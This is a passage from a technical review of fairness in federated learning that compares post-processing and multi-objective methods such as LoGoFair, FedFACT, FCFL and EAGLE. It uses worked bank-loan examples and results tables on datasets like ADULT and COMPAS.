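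The three banks couldn't combine their local results in this way, because each bank measures its models on different people. Suppose Bank 1 has an easy population and a model at (0.05, 0.05), while Bank 2 has a harder population and its best model is at (0.30, 0.30). The local hypervolumes are 0.90 and 0.49. The combined hypervolume is also 0.90, since Bank 1's result dominates Bank 2's, but this doesn't show which model would work better for Bank 2's customers.

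The results would be comparable only if the banks tested all their models on the same pooled data. The combined hypervolume would then be at least as high as that of any one bank's models, because adding models can't reduce the area. It could be much higher, but the banks would benefit from the wider choice only if they shared their models with one another.

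## How much accuracy local and global fairness cost

To judge whether a low hypervolume could be improved, the banks would need to know the highest accuracy any model could reach within given limits on local and global disparity. Hamman and Dutta calculate this maximum from the outcomes recorded at each client. Duan and colleagues also use a trained model's predictions, which brings the calculated maximum closer to what the banks could achieve.

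### A ceiling from the outcomes alone

Hamman and Dutta call their calculation the Accuracy and Global-Local Fairness Optimality Problem, or AGLFOP. With Z for gender, S for the client, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the decision, it is

minimise Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to I(Z; Ŷ) ≤ ε(global) and I(Z; Ŷ | S) ≤ ε(local)

The two limits are measured in bits of mutual information, as in the earlier decomposition. The data fix how many men and women at each client have each outcome. The solver sets only the share of each category that receives a positive decision, which is eight numbers for two clients. The problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

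Suppose all 200 borrowers in the earlier loan table belong to one bank. Approving everyone who repaid and nobody else gives 100% accuracy. This approves 80% of men and 60% of women, a disparity of about 0.035 bits, so the highest possible accuracy is 100% under any disparity limit above that. Under a limit of zero it is 90%, which is also the most that the error bound for demographic parity allows.

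Neither figure depends on what the bank knows about its applicants, such as their income, age and past defaults. The solver can therefore separate future defaulters from everyone else even if no real model could. The result is a valid upper bound, but it may be far above what the bank could achieve.

To lower the ceiling, Hamman and Dutta suggest allowing only classifiers derived from a trained model. For each group, the bank may keep the model's decisions, reverse them, replace them with a fixed answer, or choose among these options at random. The model in the loan table is 84% accurate and approves 80 men and 52 women. The most accurate way to equalise the approval rates under this rule is to approve 28 of the 48 refused women, chosen at random. On average, 7 of them would repay and 21 would default, a net increase of 14 errors that reduces accuracy to 77%. A bank that could rank the refused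 women by risk would lose less accuracy.

On artificial data, Hamman and Dutta find that whether the local or global fairness limit lowers accuracy more depends on how the clients differ. If both clients have the same gender mix, tightening either limit lowers accuracy. If one client serves mostly women and the other mostly men, the global limit accounts for most of the lost accuracy. If men have better outcomes at one client and women at the other, the local limit does.

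Setting both limits to zero can be very restrictive, because clients with different gender mixes must match each other's rates of positive decisions. In an artificial example where one client is 90% women and the other 90% men, Hamman and Dutta report that no model that meets both limits can be more than 64% accurate.

### The linear program

Duan and colleagues start from rates of correct prediction. Let z(y, a, k) be the share of people with true outcome y, in group a at client k, whom the model classifies correctly, and let p(y, a, k) be these people's share of all records. Accuracy is then a weighted sum:

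accuracy = Σ p(y, a, k) z(y, a, k)

Equalized odds requires these rates to be similar for the two groups. The local limit applies to every outcome y at every client k:

|z(y, 0, k) − z(y, 1, k)| ≤ ε(k)

The global limit applies to the same rates averaged over clients, where w(y, a, k) is the share of group a's members with outcome y who are at client k:

|Σₖ w(y, 0, k) z(y, 0, k) − Σₖ w(y, 1, k) z(y, 1, k)| ≤ ε(global)

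For equal opportunity, the program keeps only the limits for the positive outcome. The program is linear in z, so standard software solves it quickly. With 50 clients and two possible outcomes, it has only 200 unknowns.

With these limits alone, the solver would set every rate to 1. Duan and colleagues therefore also require the rates to be achievable. A bank that lowers its approval threshold approves more of the people who would repay and refuses fewer of those who would default. Moving the threshold from one extreme to the other traces a curve of these two rates, and no model that uses the same information can achieve rates beyond it. With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface, and the work needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

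Duan and colleagues replace the region under the curve with a simplex, which is a triangle when there are two outcomes. One corner is the model's own pair of rates, and the other two are the rates from approving everyone and refusing everyone. Randomly mixing these three rules can achieve the rates at any point in the triangle.

In the loan table, the model approves 90% of the men who repaid and refuses 60% of the men who defaulted. For women the rates are 80% and 90%. If the bank requires exact equalized odds, the best pair of rates inside both triangles is 86.3% and 61.6%, and accuracy falls from 84% to 78.9%.

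### From target rates to decisions

The method is a form of post-processing, which leaves training alone and changes a model's predictions afterwards. In-processing, by contrast, builds fairness into training. Post-processing lets the banks try many different limits without retraining the model. It takes four steps:

1. The clients train a shared model with FedAvg.
2. Each client applies the model to validation data and tells the server what share of its records falls into each combination of group, true outcome and prediction.
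3. The server solves the linear program and sends each client the target rates for its two groups.
4. Each client works out how often to keep the model's answer and how often to replace it with a fixed one.

To reach 86.3% and 61.6% in the example, the bank keeps the model's decision for 95.9% of men and refuses the other 4.1% regardless of their records. It keeps the decision for 68.5% of women and approves the other 31.5%.

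Demographic parity needs a different program, because it depends on how many people the model approves rather than how many it classifies correctly. The unknowns are the probabilities of changing a yes to a no and a no to a yes, for each group at each client. On the loan table, this program approves 28 refused women at random, as the restricted version of AGLFOP does, so it gives the same 77%.

### Measured losses on three datasets

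Duan and colleagues tested demographic parity on ADULT, which they split between people with and without a doctorate. They tested equal opportunity on PublicCoverage, the 50-state census data on health insurance described earlier. They tested equalized odds on about 10,000 images of skin lesions covering four diagnoses, with each of five age groups as a client. The sensitive attribute was gender for ADULT and the skin images, and race for PublicCoverage. Local disparity is the average over clients, and all results are averages of five runs.

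| Dataset | Limits enforced | Accuracy | Local disparity | Global disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | None (FedAvg) | 84.5% | 0.287 | 0.226 |
| ADULT | Local and global | 81.0% | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| ADULT | Local only | 81.0% | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| ADULT | Global only | 81.0% | 0.155 | 0.003 |
| PublicCoverage | None (FedAvg) | 77.8% | 0.103 | 0.062 |
| PublicCoverage | Local and global | 76.4% | 0.041 | 0.001 |
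| PublicCoverage | Local only | 76.5% | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| PublicCoverage | Global only | 76.6% | 0.163 | 0.001 |
| Skin images | None (FedAvg) | 75.4% | 0.421 | 0.198 |
| Skin images | Local and global | 69.4% | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| Skin images | Local only | 69.5% | 0.116 | 0.161 |
| Skin images | Global only | 74.9% | 0.241 | 0.048 |

On ADULT, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 75.2% of the time and has no fairness gap. FedAvg is 9.3 points more accurate, and the fairness limits take away 3.5 of those points, more than a third of the improvement.

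On ADULT, enforcing both limits reduces accuracy no more than enforcing either one, likely because of the way the records are split between the two clients. Few people have a doctorate, so one client holds nearly all the records, and closing the gap there almost closes the pooled gap too. The small client has little effect on overall accuracy but counts for half of the average local disparity, which would also explain why local disparity is still 0.155 when only the global limit applies.

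On the skin images, nearly all of the 6-point loss in accuracy comes from the local limits. The global limit alone reduces accuracy by 0.5 points but leaves an average local disparity of 0.241. A hospital network that reported only pooled fairness would see an improvement with little loss of accuracy, but would miss the local disparity that remains. On PublicCoverage, reporting only pooled fairness would hide the rise in local disparity described earlier.

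Duan and colleagues also compared their post-processing method with four methods that change training. On ADULT, those four were 77.0% to 79.7% accurate, and post-processing was at least 1.3 points more accurate. FairFed, one of the four, had a slightly lower local disparity than post-processing, at 0.031. On PublicCoverage, three of the four were within 0.1 points of the accuracy of post-processing with both limits, but had larger local disparities, global disparities, or both. Post-processing was also faster, taking 18.8 seconds on ADULT compared with 27.9 for the fastest alternative.

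### Adding noise to protect privacy

The shares that clients send in step 2 reveal some information about their customers, especially when the client is small. Duan and colleagues tested a version in which clients add random noise to the shares before sending them. This provides differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's record can only slightly change the probability of any message. A smaller value of the parameter ε, which is unrelated to the fairness limits, makes the guarantee stricter.

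On ADULT, accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 82.0% at every noise level, but fairness got worse as the noise increased. Without noise, local disparity was 0.019 and global disparity was 0.015. They rose to 0.024 and 0.017 with ε = 1, and to 0.076 and 0.072 with ε = 0.05. The noise makes the server solve the program for slightly wrong populations, so its target rates no longer equalise the real populations.

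The noise each client adds is inversely proportional to its number of records. With ε = 0.05, a client with 10,000 records adds noise of about 0.002 to each share, while a client with 200 adds about 0.1, which could be larger than the share itself. The test used only two clients, so it provides little evidence about networks of many small ones. The noise also protects only the shares, so FedAvg training would need its own protection.

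### Whether the loss is the minimum

The program that Duan and colleagues run can overstate the minimum accuracy loss, because it searches only the simplex inside the region of achievable rates and a better solution may lie outside the simplex. Their description of the framework as finding the minimum loss is correct for a search over the full region.

In the earlier exam example, the most accurate pass marks had an error rate of 4.5%, and the best common pass mark satisfied equal opportunity with an error rate of 4.9%, so the true minimum loss is 0.4 points. The program would report a loss of 1.1 points because the simplex doesn't contain that common pass mark. Its best solution is to fail 4.5% of advantaged candidates at random, which gives an error rate of 5.6%. Failing candidates at random does worse because it affects strong and weak candidates alike, whereas a higher pass mark fails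 those whose exam results are least conclusive.

The theory also assumes that the model outputs each person's true probability of every outcome. A network trained on limited data only estimates these probabilities, and the clients then estimate the rates from a validation sample. Duan and colleagues set both limits to 0.01, but on test data local disparity was 0.039 on ADULT and 0.113 on the skin images. The validation set for the skin images has about 2,000 pictures, an average of 50 for each combination of age group, gender and diagnosis. With 50 pictures, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the sample is too small to enforce a limit of 1 point reliably.

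The drop in accuracy also depends on which models are acceptable. The final predictor needs each person's group as an input at decision time. A lender may not have that information, or may not be allowed to use it this way, and without it the lowest achievable loss is the same or higher.

The predictor also decides partly by chance. In the loan example, two women with identical records can get different decisions, and the bank approves almost a third of women without regard to their records. Some of these women will default, which harms them as well as the bank. A refused man could fairly object that the bank had turned him down at random.

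### LoGoFair's thresholds

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this randomness in LoGoFair, a post-processing method for yes-or-no predictions. It adjusts the threshold for each group at each client. For demographic parity, their formula for the best classifier simplifies to approving an applicant whose probability of repaying is at least

½ ± ½ × (λ/Pₐ + μₖ/Pₐₖ)

The sign is plus for one group and minus for the other. Pₐ is group a's share of all applicants, and Pₐₖ is the share of all applicants who are in group a and use client k. λ enforces the global limit and is the same at every client, and μₖ enforces the local limit at client k.

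If half of all applicants are men and λ is 0.05, every bank raises its threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 for men and lowers it to 0.45 for women. Suppose men at Bank 1 make up 10% of all applicants, and women at Bank 1 make up another 10%. If Bank 1's gap is still too large, setting its own μ to 0.01 moves its thresholds to 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women.

To find these values, each client adjusts its own μₖ for the current λ, then tells the server which way to move λ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the results settled within 10 rounds. They prove that the resulting rule is the most accurate one possible within both fairness limits, if the probabilities are correct and no large group of people share exactly the same probability. In practice, the probabilities are only estimates. Like the linear program, the rule also needs the sensitive attribute at decision time.

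On ADULT, with five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, LoGoFair reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 82.1%. The largest local gap fell from 0.192 to 0.049, and the global gap fell from 0.176 to 0.020. With both limits set to zero, the largest local gap on test data was still 0.044, and accuracy was 81.9%.

### FedFACT's two versions

FedFACT, also by Zhang and colleagues, handles more than two outcomes and more than two groups. Its post-processing version extends adjusted thresholds by reweighting the probabilities of the possible outcomes for each group and client, then predicting the outcome with the highest reweighted value. Its guarantee is similar to LoGoFair's and rests on the same assumptions.

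The other version works during training and doesn't use the sensitive attribute when making decisions. Each client combines a shared model with its own and trains both on a loss whose penalty for an error depends on the person's group and true outcome. If a fairness gap exceeds its limit, the penalties change to reduce the gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the models over all rounds approaches the best trade-off, provided that the models in each round come close to minimising their current loss, which training a neural network doesn't ensure.

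They reran Duan and colleagues' method alongside both versions, which directly tests the claim of a "minimum". The table shows results for demographic parity with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, using five clients for ADULT and two for COMPAS. Here "local" means the largest disparity at any client, so the figures aren't comparable with the averages Duan and colleagues report.

| Method | ADULT accuracy | Local | Global | COMPAS accuracy | Local | Global |
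|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.231 | 0.177 | 69.7% | 0.359 | 0.277 |
| Duan and colleagues | 81.1% | 0.059 | 0.026 | 64.5% | 0.094 | 0.059 |
| FedFACT, during training | 82.0% | 0.040 | 0.001 | 61.2% | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| FedFACT, post-processing | 82.7% | 0.027 | 0.013 | 67.3% | 0.064 | 0.014 |

FedFACT's post-processing is more accurate than the linear program by 1.6 points on ADULT and 2.8 points on COMPAS, with smaller local and global fairness gaps. The linear program therefore didn't find the minimum accuracy loss in these experiments. FedFACT may not have found it either, since it also relies on estimated probabilities.

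FedFACT's in-training version does well on ADULT but poorly on COMPAS, where predicting the same outcome for every defendant would be right 54.5% of the time. Not using the sensitive attribute at decision time may explain part of the 6-point difference between FedFACT's two versions, but they differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

Zhang and colleagues give the limits for the main comparison as 0.01, but the same figures appear in their sensitivity test with both limits at zero, so it is unclear which limits produced them. They also left LoGoFair out of the comparison. LoGoFair's ADULT results come from a different train-test split and a slightly weaker FedAvg model, so they don't show which of the two methods is better.

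### Whether uneven clients lose more

Using the skin images, Duan and colleagues tested the effect of heterogeneity by changing the share of women at the five clients. They then tightened both limits from 0.3 to 0.05 and measured the drop in accuracy as a percentage of its initial value.

| Share of women at the five clients | Loss from tightening both limits | Loss from tightening only the global limit |
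|---|---|---|
| 40% at every client | 5.5% | 0% |
| 20% to 60% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% to 90% | 8.1% | 2.5% |

In the last column, the local limit was already 0.05. The 0% fits the earlier result that local fairness leads to global fairness when groups are spread evenly. The rise in total loss from 7.9% to 8.1% is too small to mean much, because the figures are averages of 10 runs with no reported spread.

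LoGoFair's results show the opposite. The table, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures, shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost relative to FedAvg at three levels of heterogeneity. ENEM contains Brazilian exam data, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Dataset | Very uneven (0.5) | Moderately uneven (5) | Similar clients (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
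| ENEM | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| CelebA | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

On all three datasets, the accuracy loss was smallest when the clients were most uneven. This may be partly because FedAvg was less accurate on uneven clients, so there was less accuracy to lose. LoGoFair also achieved less local fairness on uneven clients. On ADULT, for example, its largest local gap was 0.049 with very uneven clients and 0.036 with similar ones.

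The kind of heterogeneity may matter more than the amount. Zhang and colleagues tested FedFACT on the Dirichlet split, which changes the mix of groups, and on a second split that changes how strongly group and outcome are related at each client. Switching from the first to the second raised the loss from post-processing from 1.8 to 4.0 points on ADULT and from 2.4 to 4.7 on COMPAS, but hardly changed it on ENEM and CelebA.

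This may be because each client's error bound for demographic parity depends on the difference in outcome rates between its groups, which can stay the same when the gender mix changes. Three banks whose customers differ only in gender mix might therefore lose little accuracy by meeting both limits, while banks where men and women repay at very different rates would lose more.

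## Treating each client's loss as a separate objective

These calculations average accuracy over all records, so a model can meet both fairness limits and still predict well at one bank and badly at another. Another approach treats each client's loss as a separate objective, giving N objectives for N clients. A model is then Pareto optimal if no achievable model lowers one client's loss without raising another's. The resulting front shows trade-offs between clients but, unlike the earlier fronts between error and the demographic parity gap, doesn't show how a model treats men and women.

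### Two banks and one parameter

Suppose two banks share a model with a single parameter θ. Bank 1's loss is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Bank 2's loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Between 0 and 1, any change in θ lowers one bank's loss and raises the other's, so every value in that range is Pareto optimal.

If Bank 1 has 9,000 records and Bank 2 has 1,000, FedAvg's objective is 0.9θ² + 0.1(θ − 1)². Its minimum is at θ = 0.1, where Bank 1's loss, θ², is 0.01 and Bank 2's loss, (θ − 1)², is 0.81. Weighting the banks equally gives θ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 for each. Both models are Pareto optimal across clients, so a Pareto-optimal model can still serve a small client badly.

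Changing the weights can reach every point on this front, but some fronts contain points that no weights can reach. Cui and colleagues test their method on two artificial losses, each of which is lowest at a different point and approaches 1 further away. Halfway between the two points, both losses are 0.63. Close to the first client's best point, its loss is almost zero and the other client's is 0.98, so the average is only 0.49. Minimising the equal-weight average therefore favours one client almost completely, and no other weights lead to the halfway compromise either.

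### Multi-gradient descent

Multi-gradient descent chooses new weights at every step. Let gₖ be the gradient of client *k*'s loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The server finds the weighted combination with the smallest length:

minimise ‖Σₖ λₖgₖ‖² subject to λₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ λₖ = 1

It then moves the model against the resulting vector d = Σₖ λₖgₖ, so that θ(new) = θ − ηd.

This works because gₖ · d is at least ‖d‖² for every client. If it were smaller for some client, shifting a little weight to that client would give a combination shorter than d, which is by definition the shortest. A small enough step therefore lowers every client's loss, unless d is zero. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes this rule as maximizing the smallest improvement across the objectives.

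Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (4, 2) at Bank 1 and g₂ = (−2, 2) at Bank 2. They conflict because g₁ · g₂ = −4, so a step that follows one bank's gradient alone raises the other's loss. For two clients, the weight on the first is

λ₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖² = 12/36 = 1/3

if the result lies between 0 and 1. The combination is d = ⅓(4, 2) + ⅔(−2, 2) = (0, 2). The conflicting first components cancel, and the step uses only the second, on which the banks agree.

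*FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) makes a smaller change to FedAvg. It argues that replacing the average is unnecessary when it already helps every client. The server keeps the FedAvg direction and corrects it only enough to give each client a minimum amount of progress, set by a parameter τ. The table compares the three rules for a step size of 0.01, using the gradients to approximate the change in each loss.

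| Rule | Direction | Change in Bank 1's loss | Change in Bank 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | (3.4, 2) | −0.176 | +0.028 |
| Multi-gradient descent | (0, 2) | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.1 | (2.49, 3.06) | −0.161 | −0.011 |

Multi-gradient descent protects Bank 2, but Bank 1 improves much more slowly than under the other two rules.

### Where the procedure stops

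When d is zero, no direction lowers every client's loss to a first approximation, and the model is called Pareto stationary. Every Pareto-optimal model is stationary, but a stationary model may not be Pareto optimal. According to *AdaFed* (2024), stationary models are guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal if all the losses are convex, but neural network losses generally are not. A single client can also halt the procedure if its gradient is zero, even at a poor solution, because putting all the weight on that client makes d zero while the other clients could still improve.

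The stopping point also depends on where training starts. In the one-parameter example, the banks' gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1, so every starting point in that range is stationary. If the banks started from FedAvg's solution, θ = 0.1, multi-gradient descent would leave Bank 2's loss at 0.81. If they started from −0.5, small steps would bring θ to 0, which is the best point for Bank 1 but worse for Bank 2 than 0.1. Hartmann and colleagues call such solutions arbitrary and list the lack of control over them as the main disadvantage of methods that find a single solution.

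*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the procedure to federated learning. It scales every client's gradient to the same length, so that a client can't gain influence by exaggerating its loss. It can also keep the weights within a chosen distance of preset ones. A distance of zero gives fixed weights, as in FedAvg, and a distance of one removes the restriction. The guarantee that no client's loss will rise covers only clients that take part in a round, and only if the server receives exact gradients. When clients computed gradients from batches of 10 images, some participants' losses rose. With full batches and shrinking step sizes, the share of participants whose loss did not rise approached 100%.

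Hu and colleagues report that FedMGDA+ had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. But Irshaid and colleagues found it less accurate than FedAvg, at 39.4% compared with 48.1%, in a test with 100 clients whose data differed greatly and 5% of clients taking part in each round. FedMGDA+'s accuracy varied less between clients, but it was slightly lower for the worst-served tenth of clients, at 16.1% compared with 18.7%. At its best settings, FedPCD reached 71.9% overall and 52.9% for the worst-served tenth. None of these image experiments measures group fairness.

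### FCFL adds limits on group unfairness

Cui and colleagues combined client objectives with group fairness in 2021. Their method, FCFL, gives each client a limit εₖ on its own fairness gap:

minimise [L₁(θ), …, L_N(θ)] subject to gapₖ(θ) ≤ εₖ for every client *k*

Many models can be Pareto optimal within these limits, so FCFL looks for one that also minimizes the highest client loss. FCFL has two stages.

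**Stage 1** lowers the highest loss. Lowering only the worst client's loss could push another client's loss even higher, so FCFL replaces the maximum with a smooth function of all the losses, δ ln Σₖ exp(Lₖ/δ). With losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the function equals 0.602, slightly above the true maximum. FCFL smooths the maximum fairness gap in the same way. If the model meets the fairness limits, the next step lowers the smoothed loss. If not, it lowers the smoothed unfairness without raising the smoothed loss. FCFL reduces δ whenever progress slows, which brings each function closer to the maximum it approximates.

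**Stage 2** lowers the average loss without raising any client's loss or breaking the fairness limits. It stops when no such step exists.

Cui and colleagues' convergence proof shows that the smoothed loss never rises. The model may still break the fairness limits, because there may be no step that reduces unfairness without raising the loss.

Their largest real test used intensive-care records from 11 hospitals, each acting as a client. The task was to predict whether a patient would stay longer than a week, with race as the sensitive attribute. The results are averages over five random data splits.

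| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the worst hospital | Largest demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMPF, which minimises the highest loss | 65.8% | 61.4% | 11.9 points |
| FA, which reweights training records | 69.5% | 60.1% | 11.5 points |
| FedAvg with a fairness penalty | 67.6% | 59.3% | 11.0 points |
| FCFL, limit of 10 points | 69.1% | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| FCFL, limit of 5 points | 69.1% | 60.9% | 6.8 points |

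FCFL had the smallest gaps, and its accuracy at the worst hospital was no lower than that of most alternatives, but it missed the stricter limit by 1.8 points. On ADULT, with one client for people with a doctorate and another for everyone else, FCFL met both the 5-point and 1-point limits for race at both clients. FedAvg with a fairness penalty met only the 5-point limit.

Helping the worst client can hold back the others. In a version of the hospital test without fairness limits, FCFL was 60.5% accurate at the worst hospital, compared with 58.1% for agnostic federated learning (AFL), an earlier method that minimises the worst client's loss. But FCFL's average accuracy was lower, at 67.4% to AFL's 70.0%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some clients may stop improving.

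### mFairFL corrects conflicting gradients

*Multi-Dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the fairness limit to the whole population rather than to each client. Its method, mFairFL, adds a penalty to the training loss and increases the penalty's weight while the model exceeds the limit. Each client sends the server its loss, its fairness statistics for each group and the gradients of both. Su and colleagues leave the privacy risks of sharing this information to future work.

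The server then looks for pairs of clients whose gradients conflict and changes one to fit better with the other. To just remove the conflict, it would change Bank 1's gradient from (4, 2) to (3, 3), which is at right angles to Bank 2's (−2, 2). In practice, the server sets a target similarity that follows a moving average of how similar the two clients' gradients have been. It uses the gradients of clients with the highest losses last, so that the final average conflicts least with them. Reversing this order made both client fairness and group fairness worse on all three datasets.

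The table shows results for five clients with very different data. The demographic parity figure is the distance between a group's positive rate and the overall rate, the second of the two definitions given earlier. The last column measures how unequal performance is between clients, and lower is better.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Client unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
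| ADULT, FedMGDA+ | 83.7% | 0.238 | 0.063 |
| ADULT, FairFed | 75.6% | 0.009 | 0.244 |
| ADULT, mFairFL | 79.2% | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| COMPAS, FedMGDA+ | 63.5% | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| COMPAS, FairFed | 55.1% | 0.009 | 0.186 |
| COMPAS, mFairFL | 59.6% | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| BANK, FedMGDA+ | 87.4% | 0.084 | 0.065 |
| BANK, FairFed | 82.4% | 0.003 | 0.164 |
| BANK, mFairFL | 84.4% | 0.005 | 0.028 |

FairFed treats groups almost equally but serves some clients much better than others, while FedMGDA+ does the reverse. mFairFL does well on both kinds of fairness but is 3.0 to 4.5 points less accurate than FedMGDA+. Its result on BANK is weak evidence of a useful trade-off, because its 84.4% accuracy is lower than the 88% from predicting "no" for every customer, which would also have no demographic parity gap.

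Su and colleagues also report that mFairFL reached 85.3% accuracy on ADULT in a separate test of client fairness. They don't give the group gaps for that test, so the higher accuracy may have come with less group fairness.

### Anti-Matthew FL equalises unfairness as well as accuracy

*Anti-Matthew FL* (Gao, Yao and Wei, 2023) addresses the concern that clients with poor data get a poor model, make worse decisions with it and then collect worse data. The name refers to the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Like FCFL, the method limits unfairness between groups at each client. It also limits how far each client's loss and unfairness can be from the average over clients.

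Training has three stages. The first minimises the average loss within the limits on group unfairness. The second makes losses and unfairness more even across clients without raising the average loss. The third lowers the highest loss without raising any other client's. On the ADULT dataset, no stage on its own met all the limits.

Gao and colleagues measure group unfairness as the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates, which for two groups is half the equal opportunity gap. The table gives their ADULT results, again with race as the sensitive attribute and one client for people with doctorates. q-FFL is the training objective that q-FedAvg optimizes, and FedMDFG is a multi-objective method for client fairness.

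| Method | Average accuracy | Spread of accuracy across clients | Group unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.7% | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| q-FFL | 76.6% | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| FedMDFG | 76.6% | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| FCFL | 76.4% | 0.049 | 0.014 |
| Anti-Matthew FL | 76.9% | 0.028 | 0.004 |

Anti-Matthew FL had the most even accuracy across clients and the lowest group unfairness, and its accuracy was less than 1 point below FedAvg's. The gap was much larger on US census data with 51 clients, where Anti-Matthew FL reached 62.4% and FedAvg 70.2%. Gao and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy there as 0.7% or less, but they compare their method only with others that reduce group unfairness.

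### CR-FMOL limits the direction with a cone

Rao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers*, tried to make the stopping point of multi-gradient descent less arbitrary. Their method, CR-FMOL, restricts the vector of client weights to a cone within a chosen angle of the equal-weight vector. With two clients and an angle of 15 degrees, each weight must lie between 0.37 and 0.63, so the weights of ⅓ and ⅔ in the earlier example would fall just outside the cone.

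Restricting the weights can remove the guarantee that every client improves. If Bank 1's gradient were (10, 1) and Bank 2's (−1, 1), unrestricted multi-gradient descent would put a weight of 0.09 on Bank 1 and move along (0, 1). The 15-degree cone would raise that weight to 0.37 and change the direction to about (3.03, 1), which would increase Bank 2's loss. Limiting the weights in FedMGDA+ can also make a client's loss worse.

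In Rao and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, CR-FMOL was less accurate and less fair across clients than FedAvg. After about 1,000 rounds, average accuracy was 70% for FedAvg and about 50% for CR-FMOL. Narrowing CR-FMOL's cone from 30 to 15 degrees reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across clients from 27.7 to 25.4 points, but FedAvg's was still lower, at 24.6.

Rao and colleagues write that CR-FMOL catches up at round 1,550, but they also state that their hardware allowed at most 1,000 rounds per configuration. Their conclusion describes the recovery as expected. The paper claims an improvement of "up to X%" for the worst client, with no number filled in. They did not test group fairness.

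### Whether equal client performance helps group fairness

Making losses more equal across clients can help a demographic group if its members are concentrated at a client where the model performs poorly. Giving that client more weight should then reduce the group's errors. But a model can be equally accurate at every client and still approve men much more often than women, as the loan table at the start showed.

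In experiments on ADULT, q-FFL and FedMDFG made accuracy more even across clients, but their effect on group fairness depended on the measure. The difference in true positive rates between groups rose by about 40%, while the difference in accuracy between groups fell from 0.049 to 0.039 with q-FFL and 0.044 with FedMDFG. The small client of people with doctorates again counts for half of each average, so a few predictions can change these figures.

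On the census data, q-FFL halved the spread of accuracy across clients and reduced the difference in true positive rates from 0.031 to 0.024, but its average accuracy fell by 11 points. On the hospital data, it barely changed either fairness measure. FedMGDA+'s large demographic parity gaps in Su and colleagues' tests also suggest that treating clients equally is no substitute for limiting group unfairness. Those tests don't show whether FedMGDA+ made the gaps worse, because they include no group fairness results for ordinary FedAvg.

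### Equal loss gaps when some data are harder

Equal losses can also be a poor goal for the clients themselves. Suppose Bank 2's customers are harder to predict, so that its loss is (θ − 1)² + 0.5 and can't fall below 0.5. Bank 1's loss is still θ². The losses are equal at θ = 0.75, where both are about 0.56. Bank 1 then has a much worse model than it could have, only because Bank 2's customers are harder to predict.

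Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, propose equalising each client's loss gap instead:

rₖ(θ) = Lₖ(θ) − Lₖ*

Here Lₖ* is the lowest loss the client could achieve by training on its own data. In the example, the loss gaps are both 0.25 at θ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 at Bank 1 and 0.75 at Bank 2. If the clients' best losses are the same, equalizing the loss gaps is the same as equalizing the losses.

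Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds a penalty for the variance of the loss gaps to the average loss. This gives client *k* the weight

wₖ = 1 + (4λ/(K − 1)) Σⱼ (rₖ − rⱼ)

where K is the number of clients, the sum runs over the other clients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With loss gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.84 and 1.16. With λ = 1, they are −0.6 and 2.6. A negative weight means that the first client's training step raises its own loss, so a strong penalty can equalise the gaps by making the better-served client worse off.

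Erraji and colleagues showed this effect on DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using five clients that each had a different share of ambiguous images. A negative loss gap means the client did better with the shared model than by training alone.

| Method | Largest loss gap | Smallest loss gap | Variance of loss gaps | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
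| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 84.3% |
| EAGLE, λ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8% |

With λ = 0.3, the worst-served client did slightly better than under FedAvg, but the loss gaps were no more equal. With λ = 3, the gaps were almost equal, but every client would have had a lower loss by training alone. On a set of handwritten characters divided very unevenly among ten clients, λ = 1 gave a better balance. The variance fell from 0.033 to 0.020, while balanced accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 68.7%. The largest loss gap fell from 0.106 to 0.073, but this decrease is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.170 and 0.123.

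EAGLE needs an estimate of each client's best loss, which is hardest to obtain for small clients. A bank with few records may train a poor model on its own and overestimate its best loss. Its loss gap then looks smaller than it is, and EAGLE gives it less weight.

Group unfairness could also persist when loss gaps are equal. If a hospital that serves mostly Black patients has poor records, its best achievable loss is high, so a shared model can satisfy loss gap parity while making more errors there than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' work suggests that better records might reduce those errors, but EAGLE treats the high loss as a fixed property of the client. Erraji and colleagues did not measure differences between demographic groups.

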